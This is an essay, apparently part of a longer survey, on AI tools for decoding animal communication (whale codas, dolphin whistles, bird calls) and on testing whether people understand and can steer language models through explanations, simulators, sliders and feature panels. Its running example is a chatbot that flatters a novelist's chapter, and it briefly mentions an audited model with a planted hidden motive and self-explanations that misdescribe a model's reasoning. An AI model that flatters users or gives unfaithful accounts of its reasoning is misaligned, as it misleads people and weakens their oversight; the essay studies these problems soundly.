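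Scoring also gets harder, because a picture shows where cells are, which is enough to judge "form a cluster" but not "stop dividing" or "become visible to the immune system". To judge those goals, the scorer would need measurements such as gene activity and a model like CellWhisperer to compare them with the goal. The scorer would also have to pass the kind of test that BioReason failed, since one that depends mostly on the wording of the goal would give almost any outcome a passing score.

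Le and colleagues also imagine the reverse, in which tissues use a language model to express their needs to people. Because the model would be trained on human writing about tissues, it could produce a moving request on behalf of a liver without using any measurements of that liver. A reasonable first test would be to swap in measurements from a different liver and check whether the request changes.

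## Interfaces to animal communication

Building an interface to an animal is in most ways harder than building one to a liver, even though the animal already communicates. Gene names connect a cell's measurements to a huge body of English text, but nobody has a text that pairs a whale's sounds with their translations. Researchers can read and alter every activation in a language model, but with a wild whale they have only the sounds it makes and what it does around the time it makes them. They also can't copy the whale to repeat a test from the same starting point. A chatbot starts each conversation afresh, so a user can give it the same chapter under two different authors' names and compare the responses. A whale that has heard a sound once may react differently the second time.

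### Collecting the calls

Before looking for meaning in a call, researchers have to record it and work out which animal made it. Sperm whales spend only about ten minutes of each hour near the surface, according to a Gizmodo report on SoylentNews. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, studies a community of them off the Caribbean island of Dominica and now has an underwater glider that listens for whales and steers itself towards them. Marine Technology News' *Project CETI Tracks Sperm Whale Conversations in Real Time* reports that the glider might follow one whale for months, although it can detect only a whale's direction, not its exact position.

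Someone then has to work out which whale made each call and categorise it by hand. Shane Gero, the project's lead biologist, told National Geographic that this limits how much the team can learn from the recordings. Dolphin researchers have the same problem. Dolphin Team's *OpenWhistle* (2026), the largest public collection of dolphin sounds, contains about 180,000 whistles recorded over five years. Experts have labelled 8,354 of them, or about 5%, as one of ten types. Seven of these types are *signature whistles*, each distinctive to one dolphin and used somewhat like a name. The labels record the type of whistle but not why the dolphin made it.

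### Answering questions about a recording

NatureLM-audio, from the Earth Species Project, answers English questions about animal sounds, much as CellWhisperer answers questions about gene profiles. One network turns the audio into numbers, and another converts these into a form that a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters can take in place of words. The Llama model then writes the answer. Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024, *NatureLM-audio*) trained the system on recordings paired with text people had written about them, and added human speech and music.

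The model was 34.3% accurate at naming 200 species kept out of its training, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It achieved this when writing out each animal's full classification, from phylum down to species, and scored 18.1% when using common names. It also distinguished birds' songs from their shorter calls 87% of the time. A version trained with speech and music was right 67.7% of the time when deciding whether a recording contained one zebra finch or several. A version trained without them answered "more than one" every time and scored 50%, so some of the ability to count birds seems to come from practice at counting human speakers.

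Biologists need to know much more than which species is calling. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) built a wider benchmark and found that NatureLM-audio did poorly on most of it. They then trained the model further on 44 million pairs of audio and text, some made by mixing calls into artificial scenes. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the resulting model with that from Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose audio model.

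| Task | NatureLM-audio before | NatureLM-audio after | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right description of a sound | 28.7 | 97.9 | 43.6 |
| Identify the animal's behaviour | 33.7 | 87.1 | 56.7 |
| Detect an alarm call | 58.8 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| Choose which species called first | 29.2 | 47.2 | 36.1 |
| Match crow calls to examples | 24.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 |

These are large gains, but Plachouras and colleagues trained a separate model for each group of tasks, so no single model has all the scores in the "after" column. The score for counting the species in a recording fell slightly. The score for alarm calls, the task in the table closest to what people mean by translation, rose to only about three points above that of a model with no special training on animals. The answers can also depend on the wording of the question, as they do with Activation Oracles. Earth Species Project's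 *What if a Model Knows More Than it Can Say?* (2026) describes merging NatureLM-audio with the language model it came from, which made NatureLM-audio better at following varied instructions.

All of these answers use human categories. "Alarm" is a label an observer wrote down after watching a bird, and the model learns which sounds go with that label. If observers had misunderstood a call, a model with a perfect score would reproduce their mistake.

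### Predicting and generating calls

DolphinGemma is a model with about 400 million parameters that processes dolphin sounds without using English. It splits the sounds into tokens and predicts the next token, as a language model does with words. Google trained it on recordings from the Wild Dolphin Project, which has studied a community of Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. Because the model predicts sounds, it can also generate them, and in early tests it produced whistles and burst pulses, which are rapid series of clicks.

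Google's April 2025 announcement of DolphinGemma gives no test scores. Google planned to release the model openly that summer, but Google DeepMind's page for it still described it as in development in August 2026. Better prediction of dolphin sounds would show that the model had found regularities in them, but not what a generated whistle means to a dolphin.

The Wild Dolphin Project has borrowed a method from genetics to find patterns that recur across recordings. In *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment*, Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner (2026) line up recordings and leave gaps wherever that improves the match. Suppose the sounds in one recording are numbered 1, 5, 9 and those in another 1, 5, 7, 9. Only the first two match when the recordings are lined up from the start, but a gap after the 5 in the shorter recording makes all three of its sounds match. Real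 sounds never repeat exactly, so the method scores each pair by similarity instead of counting exact matches. It found synchronised burst pulses in fights, which biologists already knew about, so the result is a good check that the method works but not yet a discovery.

The project's other system, CHAT, is an underwater computer that plays invented whistles, so it doesn't need to decode the dolphins' own. Each whistle stands for something dolphins like to play with, such as a scarf or a piece of seagrass. Researchers demonstrate the system to each other in the water and hope that the dolphins will copy a whistle to ask for the object. When the computer recognises a copy, the diver hears through headphones which object to hand over. Like the neologisms that Hewitt and colleagues trained, these whistles are new words for both sides.

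### The search for units in sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange *codas*, short patterned sequences of clicks. In 2024, researchers at MIT and Project CETI analysed almost 9,000 of them, recorded over a decade, and found 156 distinct kinds. Infobae's *El mar habla* (2026) lists the four features that combine to make them:

- rhythm
- tempo
- rubato, the small changes of timing that whales make to stay in step with each other
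- ornamentation, the extra clicks they sometimes add.

Gašper Beguš, the project's lead linguist, used a generative model to look for other features of codas. The model pairs a network that invents codas with one that tries to tell them from real ones. Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports that frequency mattered in the invented codas. When Beguš then removed the silences between clicks in real recordings, people could hear two versions of the same coda. Ground News' *Sperm Whale Clicks Contain Vowel-Like Sounds, New Study Finds* describes a follow-up study from April 2026 that covered 3,948 codas from 15 whales. The study sorted them into "a-codas" and "i-codas", which differ in roughly the way vowels do and change with the sounds around them.

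This is evidence of structure, and the researchers claim no more than that. The April study states that "the meanings conveyed by sperm whale codas have not been established". They also found the frequency feature indirectly. A network uses whatever helps it imitate codas, which could include by-products of click production that other whales ignore.

### Translating without paired text

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked whether anyone could learn to translate whale sounds with no example translations at all. The vec2vec method translates between embedding spaces without pairs, but it relies on both models having read similar material, and whales don't discuss smartphones. Goldwasser and colleagues assume four things instead:

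- A correct translation exists, namely what a mermaid fluent in both languages would write. Where English has no words, she might write "(something about echolocation)".
- Different whale texts have different translations.
- The correct translator is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The learner has a *prior*, which scores how plausible an English text is as a translation of an animal's communication and never rules out a correct one. A language model that has read about whales might supply it.

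The learner then picks the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall. If f is a candidate translator, x₁ to xₘ are the recorded texts and ρ is the prior, it maximises

log ρ(f(x₁)) + log ρ(f(x₂)) + … + log ρ(f(xₘ))

Their example uses Welsh. Suppose someone who knows no Welsh has three sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. They also know four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans). *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it must mean "shark". *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it means "salmon", and *bennog* then means "herring". From the second sentence alone, *eog* could have meant "shark", "salmon" or "herring".

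In a model based on such networks of facts, they prove that with 99% probability the share of mistranslated texts is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the English facts cover, r is the number of things the animals communicate about, d is the average number of facts about each thing, and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the two sets of facts agree. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks only with more facts about each thing or closer agreement.

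A second model assumes that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language, but it assumes nothing about grammar. If one possible translation in ten is nonsense, a translator that gets everything wrong will avoid nonsense on 100 different texts with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Of a million such translators, about 27 would avoid nonsense on 100 texts, and probably none would on 200. But if the animals have only 20 different messages, about 12% of the wrong translators would avoid nonsense, however long the researchers record. Richer communication is easier to translate because a wrong translator has more chances to produce nonsense.

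A mistranslation also has to be consistent with the rest of the text to be plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, which gave an opening that mentions coming back from "the reef" about the same probability as one that mentions "the ocean basin". When the next paragraph described sea turtles at the reef, the version with "reef" in the opening was about 10,000 times more probable than the version with "ocean basin". Changing the later "reef" to "basin" as well didn't make the mistranslation plausible, presumably because GPT-3 had learned that turtles don't live in the deep ocean.

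The theorems concern whether the data could identify the right translator, not whether a computer could find it in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues checked them only on artificial languages, with no more than ten things to talk about in the first model. It is uncertain whether real whale communication meets the richness condition. Maier (2026) reports in *Listening to the Deep* that there are about 22 catalogued coda types, two of which make up about two-thirds of all recordings. With frequencies that uneven, a coda's type carries at most about 3 bits. The 156 kinds found in 2024 could carry up to 7.3 bits if whales used them equally often, and sequences of codas could carry more. There may also be too little data, since vec2vec could fail with 10,000 examples and the 2024 study had fewer codas than that.

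Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. No plausibility score can rule this out.

### Playback as a test of meaning

Biologists test what a call means by playing it to animals and watching what they do. A synthetic alarm call that carries the meaning of a real one should send the animals running for cover. But they might also run from any sudden noise, or from the loudspeaker, so the experimenter needs controls: recordings of real alarm calls, other synthetic calls of the same length and loudness, and noise. It also helps to use several examples of each, in case the animals react to an oddity in one recording, and to have someone score the reactions without knowing which sound was played.

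King and Janik (2013) played wild bottlenose dolphins copies of their own signature whistles, along with control whistles that included signatures from a population they had never met. The dolphins called back to their own whistles but not to the controls, so they were not answering just any dolphin-like sound. Robinson and colleagues cite the experiment as a demonstration that dolphins have labels for each other. It shows that a dolphin recognises its own whistle when something else produces it, and it supports the idea that the whistle works as a form of address. It does not show whether the reply means "I'm here" or "Who's that?"

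Playback resembles steering, but animals get used to a loudspeaker, and playback may harm them. Kohlsdorf and colleagues refuse to play back the burst pulses they found in fights because the sounds might start a fight.

Ynet's *ה-AI מתחיל לפענח את שפת החיות. ומה שהוא מגלה מפתיע* (2026) describes ZF-AIM, a model trained on 1.5 million zebra finch calls that exchanges calls with the birds in real time. Such exchanges are promising for playback tests, but a finch that keeps answering shows only that the calls are good enough to get a reply. The researchers could learn more by having the model sometimes give the wrong type of call and checking whether the birds react differently.

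### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

*AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) sets out criteria for talking with an animal. According to ScienceAlert, a system has to use the animal's own signals without teaching the animal new ones, use them in a range of contexts, and get the kind of response that another member of the species would get.

Most popular examples of talking animals fail the first criterion. Some dogs press buttons that play recorded words, but Pilcher (2026) describes this in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* as, at best, a dog "speaking" human language. CHAT also fails the first criterion because its whistles are invented. The signature-whistle experiment meets the first and third criteria but covers only one context.

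Yovel and Rechavi see three obstacles to decoding animal communication with AI. First, a model can generate new calls, but it is very hard to tell which context they belong to, and people's guesses will always reflect the human way of perceiving the world. Second, AI tends to find spurious correlations, so researchers have to confirm any context it infers with controlled experiments. For example, if they record feeding dolphins mostly from one boat, a model might learn to detect "feeding" from the sound of its engine. Third, even if the decoding worked perfectly, animals may have no signals for what people most want to ask, because they signal about a limited set of things, such as danger and courtship.

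If they are right about the third obstacle, it also undermines the hope that Goldwasser and colleagues offer, because an incorrect translator has few chances to make mistakes when an animal has few messages. The two sides disagree mainly about how much animals have to say, and nobody knows yet for sperm whales.

One reply is to set more modest goals. Katie Zacarian, who leads the Earth Species Project, told Nautilus that its work will not produce a Rosetta Stone for all species, and compared the work to a microscope. Beguš hopes to understand about 20 sperm whale expressions by 2031, including some for diving and sleep, which whales have obvious reasons to signal about. CHAT suggests another reply, which is to give the animals new signals for new topics. This gives up the first criterion, and so far the new signals have stood only for toys.

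People may also be able to answer some questions without a translation. Sperm whales shorten their codas and switch to different ones when ships are near, according to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, doesn't know whether they are communicating about the ships or just coping with the noise. Researchers could check whether the codas change in the same way during equally loud storms. If they do, the whales are probably just trying to be heard.

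## Testing whether people understand and can steer the system

Playback tests an interface to whales by checking whether a whale responds to a played sound as it would to a real one. The person using an interface needs testing too, because she can misread an accurate translation. Suppose the woman with the novel tries a verbalizer and steering controls, then says she understands why the chatbot praised her chapter and can make it stop. Researchers can test the first claim by asking her to predict what the chatbot will do, and the second by giving her a goal and seeing whether she reaches it.

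### Scoring a person's predictions

Simulatability tests come in two forms. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the woman might learn that the chatbot called her chapter ready for publishers, read an explanation, and predict its verdict on the same chapter under a stranger's name. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what she wants to know, since it tests whether she understands what the verdict depends on.

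People can often predict a model fairly well without help, so researchers measure the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose she predicts the chatbot's verdicts on 20 chapters and gets 14 right without explanations and 17 right with them. Her accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85, a gain of 0.15.

Three more correct answers after a participant sees an explanation are weak evidence that the explanation helped. If she changed exactly three answers, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, all three would help one time in eight. She may also have improved through practice, as may the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, so a good study also tests people who never see an explanation.

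Explanations can also reveal the answer. Suppose 10 of the 20 explanations include a phrase like "this chapter is ready to send out", and the other 10 teach her nothing. She gets the first 10 right by copying the phrase. Her accuracy on the other 10 is still 70%, so she gets 7 of them right. Her total is 17 and the gain is 0.15, as before, although she understands the chatbot no better. Scoring the two groups separately shows a gain of 0.30 where the explanation reveals the answer and zero for the other 10.

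Counterfactual simulation makes it harder for an explanation to leak the answer, because the participant predicts the model's answer to a different question from the one explained. But if the model usually answers both questions the same way, she can score well by repeating its first answer. The test therefore needs many cases in which the model's answer changes.

Even someone who understood the model completely might not get a perfect score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same question on different runs. If the chatbot calls a chapter ready in 8 runs out of 10, the best possible prediction is "ready", which will be wrong a fifth of the time.

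### Twenty-eight people and a robot

A model's own explanations are the easiest kind to get, but there is a lot of evidence that they can misdescribe how the model reached its answer. They might still help people predict the model's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this in January 2026 with 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to PhD level. Most used language models often, but only two knew the research on explaining AI in depth.

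The test used 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", each with seven follow-ups. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4, which the participants knew only as "the robot", answered no. One follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone first altered them to match real ones in size, shape and weight. Participants had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, even if they thought it would be wrong. They predicted it first without an explanation and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. For the Oscars question, that explanation mentioned shape and weight but also the damage to the Oscars.

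| How the follow-up differed from the original | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| It changed a premise, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| It added context | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
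| It made a word like "some" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was 0.02, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. When the follow-up changed a premise, participants did worse than chance. They evidently misunderstood how GPT-4 reacts to such changes, and its explanations corrected few of them. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve" predictions for both people and model judges, which seems too strong for the people.

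Participants also wrote down their reasons, which show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. One participant worked out the robot's view on school lunches from its remark that a federal programme gives free or cheap meals to eligible students. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. That participant had predicted correctly before reading the explanation and predicted incorrectly afterwards.

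### Where the model judges disagreed

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. The average gain was about 0.31 for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, which had less room to improve because it predicted better without explanations. Both gains were many times the 0.02 for people. On the items people had also answered, the models' predictions matched the human ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

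The scoring accounts for some of the difference. People had to choose yes or no even when they had no idea, but the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. On follow-up questions written by GPT-4, its step-by-step explanations raised the share that the weaker judge answered from 57% to 91%, but the judge's accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Its overall score rose from 48% to 81%, a gain of 33 points. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 69% without the explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points. So about half of the original gain came from answering more questions.

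Explanations also helped people and judges on different questions. People gained most on follow-ups that added context. On those, the stronger judge gained only 1 or 2 points from GPT-4's explanations, because it already answered about 80% correctly without them. It gained 15 to 20 points on follow-ups that language models wrote, where people gained nothing. A researcher who used the judge to choose test questions would therefore have chosen the ones on which explanations helped people least.

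### Which kinds of explanation help a judge

Judges are cheap, so researchers can use them to compare many kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this later in the year, without human participants. GPT-5-mini predicted how three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions on the same passage, it received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

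| Explanation of the model's first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| The sentence of the passage that influenced the answer most | 13.8 |
| That sentence, with its most influential words | 8.6 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, in a language model's more fluent wording | 2.1 |
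| The most influential single words | −0.3 |

The fluent rewrite did much worse than a plain template that quoted the sentence, so readability evidently isn't what makes an explanation useful to a judge. The ranking may not carry over to other tests, though. In the January study, step-by-step reasoning and justifications given after the answer helped the judges about equally.

The winning explanation may also have worked partly by helping the judge understand the passage. Seeing Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama in particular. In one example, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only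 an Office of Western Medicine. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, as anyone who read the passage carefully could have done.

The remaining 6 points are better evidence that the judge learns something about a model from its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports this with Normalized Simulatability Gain. In this measure, a second model predicts the first model's answers to related cases, such as patients in a heart disease dataset. The first model's explanations of its own answers improved these predictions for every model evaluated, and they contained information that an outside observer could not supply.

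### Simulators that skip the explanation

A judge that already knows how to do the task may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models as judges that have to predict a text classifier's output, for example the profession it guesses from a person's biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a judge that always gave the correct profession would score 0.5.

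When the simulators received only the task description and class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of its mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The same cases are probably hard for both. Adding explanations usually raised the score only a little.

Whether an explanation made sense seemed to have little effect on the scores. In a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its concept for dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Both led to an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

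One way to prevent the shortcut is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to choose between labels like "Class 0" and "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that explanations can then leak the names. They wrote a sham explanation that gives "surgeon" as the concept behind the surgeon class. It contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it lets the simulator work out which label is which, and it outscored every real concept-based explanation method.

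Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that simulators sometimes use explanations. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and one of the four simulators showed a different pattern from the rest. They recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and including a sham explanation that leaks the labels. People can take the same shortcut of giving their own opinion, which is presumably why Hong and Roth repeatedly instructed participants to guess the robot's answer instead.

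Researchers have also used language models in place of people in other kinds of studies. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested how well algorithms learned a writer's preferences, using 30 people and a version of GPT-4o that played a participant. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgements that kept it from simulating people accurately. They present this as a case study and don't generalize to all simulated participants.

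A simulator doesn't have to match people's scores if a researcher only wants to know which of two explanations works better. It only has to rank them correctly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tested 14 models as substitutes for people in five studies of explanations, works out when a simulator will do so. Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 65% with B. A simulator that scores 80% and 75% is wrong by 10 points both times but ranks the two correctly. One that scores 72% and 75% is closer to people on A but ranks B first, because its errors on the two differ by more than the 5-point gap between people's scores. Small differences between explanations, like most of those in the January study, are therefore the hardest for a simulator to get right.

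An AI agent that audits a model with an interface is also a stand-in for a human user. Agents found a planted motive more often when they used a natural language autoencoder, which showed that its descriptions contained usable information. A person reading the same descriptions might have missed it.

### Feeling sure

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing whether they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) put a language model's explanations beneath diagrams of how AI systems reach their decisions, and measured participants' perceived understanding and perceived trust. These measures are reasonable if the goal is for people to feel comfortable with the diagrams, but they are poor evidence that anyone understood them.

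In the January study, participants rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With explanations, the average rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. The confidence ratings alone would have made the explanations look like a great success. The rise may be partly due to practice, since the explanations always came second, but practice that makes people surer without making them much more accurate is no better. Similarly, explanations had a much bigger effect on how often the weaker judge answered than on how often its answers were right.

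Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it understandable, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects what the model did. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can give people unjustified confidence in a model or hide its failures. It would still score well on perceived understanding, which mostly measures plausibility.

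Unjustified confidence can lead to *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant judges 20 chapters and gets 15 right. A reader who would get 12 right on her own reads its fluent explanations and accepts every verdict. Her score rises to 15, but she has accepted all five mistakes. A second reader accepts the 15 correct verdicts, rejects three of the mistakes and gets 18. If researchers ask both readers how well they understood the assistant, the first may well give the higher rating. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to include cases where the assistant is wrong and count how often people follow it.

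The January study did not measure this directly, because participants only predicted what the model would do and never had to decide whether to trust it. The clearest sign of trouble was that one participant gave up a correct prediction because of the remark about mail carriers. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations sometimes improved people's decisions and sometimes harmed them, depending on how faithful the explanations were.

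### When the explanation is a conversation

In all these tests, the researchers choose the explanation, so they can show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes a model that teaches through conversation, so researchers could not choose the explanation in advance. What the model explains would depend on what the person asks, and her next question would depend on what she has just understood. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because the person's replies are part of the method being tested. They expect it to make experiments hard to repeat and the effect of any single change hard to isolate.

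For example, suppose two novelists question a chatbot about how it judges chapters. One asks it to rate pairs of chapters that differ in one respect, and finds that it rates chapters with more dialogue higher. The other asks "What makes writing good?" and gets platitudes. If the first novelist then predicts its ratings better, the chatbot may have taught her well, or she may just have asked better questions. Repeating the test would not settle which, because people with the same background prefer to learn in different ways, and small changes in wording can greatly change the chatbot's reply.

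Researchers could still randomly assign people to either the conversation or a fixed written explanation, then test everyone on the same new chapters. That would show whether the conversation helps on average, but not which part of it helps. They could also give the transcript to people who weren't in the conversation. If those people do as well as the ones who asked the questions, taking part added little.

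The right test also depends on the person's goal. Testing her on new examples can show whether she has learned a concept, as with the imagined chess tutor. When the goal is to use what she has learned to improve the model, Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the altered model does better by her own standard. They would also limit how much else may change, since otherwise she could swap in a better model without having understood anything. They concede that this test may measure only how much the model improved.

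They also suggest using language models as students for a quick, cheap check during development. The work on simulators gives a reason for caution, since a simulated student may start with most of the knowledge it is supposed to gain.

### Sliders against prompts

To test control, researchers give people a goal and a way of changing the model, then compare the results with those from typing instructions. Benchmarks like AxBench leave out the people, so they can't show whether someone would choose the right control or know when to stop increasing its strength. Very few studies include people. Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier ones that had measured how steering a model's activations affects users. One was a usability test, with 12 participants, of a tool for exploring concepts. In the other, 190 participants rated how emotional steered text was. Participants noticed the steering,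 and past a certain strength it made the text less coherent, but the study did not test whether steering helped people complete a task.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that creates sliders for each request, so the user doesn't have to name what she wants. A small Qwen model writes 30 drafts, and the program records an average activation for each. It finds up to three directions along which the drafts differ most, and another language model labels each direction after seeing the drafts from both ends. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". Moving a slider adds its direction to the activation at one layer or subtracts it, with a strength of up to 1.5 times the activation's length.

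Sixteen people experienced in writing prompts revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Half used the sliders first.

| Measure | Typing instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Time per draft (average) | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

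The time saved is impressive given that the program took about 15 seconds to produce the result of each new slider setting. People made at least as many changes with the sliders, so each change must have taken them less time on average. Still, only 11 of the 16 people preferred the sliders overall, which could be chance.

The sliders seem to help most with the gulf of envisioning, the gap between what a person intends and what they write in a prompt. All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One participant wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable and said of the "Dissonance" slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Some sliders just gave a better name to a wish the person had already stated, as when someone who wanted "more seriousness" in a message recognised it in "Formality".

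The evidence on task success is weaker because it consists only of participants' own opinions, and nobody else compared the quality of the drafts. The typing condition offered no suggestions, so a list of adjectives to click might have saved as much effort as the sliders, without any steering. The sliders were also not very precise. When asked whether a slider changed only what its label described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5, barely above the neutral 4.

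A second comparison did measure the output. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, asked 14 people to rate their tastes, for instance on a scale from budget to luxury, and then had them use a chatbot for tasks like choosing gifts or restaurants. Each person tried four versions:

- one with a slider for the relevant taste
- one that began by asking them to choose between pairs of sample answers, and set the steering strength from their choices
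- one that adjusted the strength whenever their messages sounded dissatisfied
- a plain version that they could only prompt.

Bo and colleagues then measured how far each chatbot's answers leaned towards one end of the scale by comparing them with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. The correlation between people's stated tastes and the answers they got was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the sample answers, 0.26 with the automatic adjustment and 0.11 with prompting alone.

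The 0.59 is misleading, because the steering strength in that version had almost no correlation with how the answers leaned (0.04). One participant's choices had set the chatbot firmly to "budget", and the participant had to keep asking for luxury options to correct it. The good match in that version therefore probably came more from the users' messages than from the steering. The slider's result is better supported, since its setting did correlate with how the answers leaned (0.54). However, the correlations apparently count several turns from each of the 14 people, which makes them look more certain than they are.

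Participants didn't report feeling more in control or more satisfied with any of the steered versions than with prompting. A study that had only asked for opinions would have missed the slider's advantage. In *DimSteer*, opinions were the only evidence on whether the writing got worse. The two studies included 30 people in total, so both results are promising but preliminary.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a tool that turns preferences in a user's prompt into sliders, menus and switches, which change the prompt rather than the model's activations. A study with 12 people compared the tool with ordinary prompting. According to Mallavarapu and Gu, such controls can already make it easier to adjust a preference the user has put into words. To find out what steering activations adds, researchers would have to give people the same slider twice, once connected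 to the prompt and once to the activations.

### Fixing a fault without understanding it

Feature panels give the user many more controls, one for each item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes a project that used Goodfire's tools to make such a panel for people without technical training. Existing panels overwhelmed these users with options. They most valued setting up a persona for a particular purpose, which a short prompt can also do.

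Labarta and colleagues tested a panel with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. Their job was to find and correct two faults in versions of CLIP. In the first, writing laid over a photograph misled the model about what the photograph showed. In the second, the model guessed lower-status jobs for women than for men. The panel listed the dictionary items that had contributed most to the wrong answer, with example pictures for each. A slider m, from −1 to 1, changed an item's strength from a to

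a′ = a(1 + m)

so that −1 removed the item and 1 doubled it. One participant turned items down and up until "zebra" fell from 72% to 11% and "banana" rose to 80%.

All eight participants corrected both faults, but one of them fixed the first on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong or which item was responsible. Only one participant understood what the slider did. Others thought it adjusted the network's weights or trained the network further. The faults were also easy to guess from the pictures, and the study didn't compare the panel with any other way of fixing them, so it doesn't show that the panel would help with a subtle fault.

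The panel did change how people judged an explanation. Before they could steer, the two participants who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. This gives some support to Benabdallah's argument that people understand a system better by manipulating it than by having it explained to them. But steering always came second, so some of the change may be due to familiarity with the task. Several participants also doubted their own success, warning that fixing one picture might not fix others and that altering one item might have side effects elsewhere.

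Researchers could test understanding and control together by asking people to predict the effect of each slider movement before they make it. Otherwise, the woman might try settings until the praise stopped and still not know whether she had removed only the flattery or all of the chatbot's enthusiasm. If she had to predict how the chatbot would judge both a strong chapter and a weak one, a wrong prediction would reveal the difference before she relied on the new setting.
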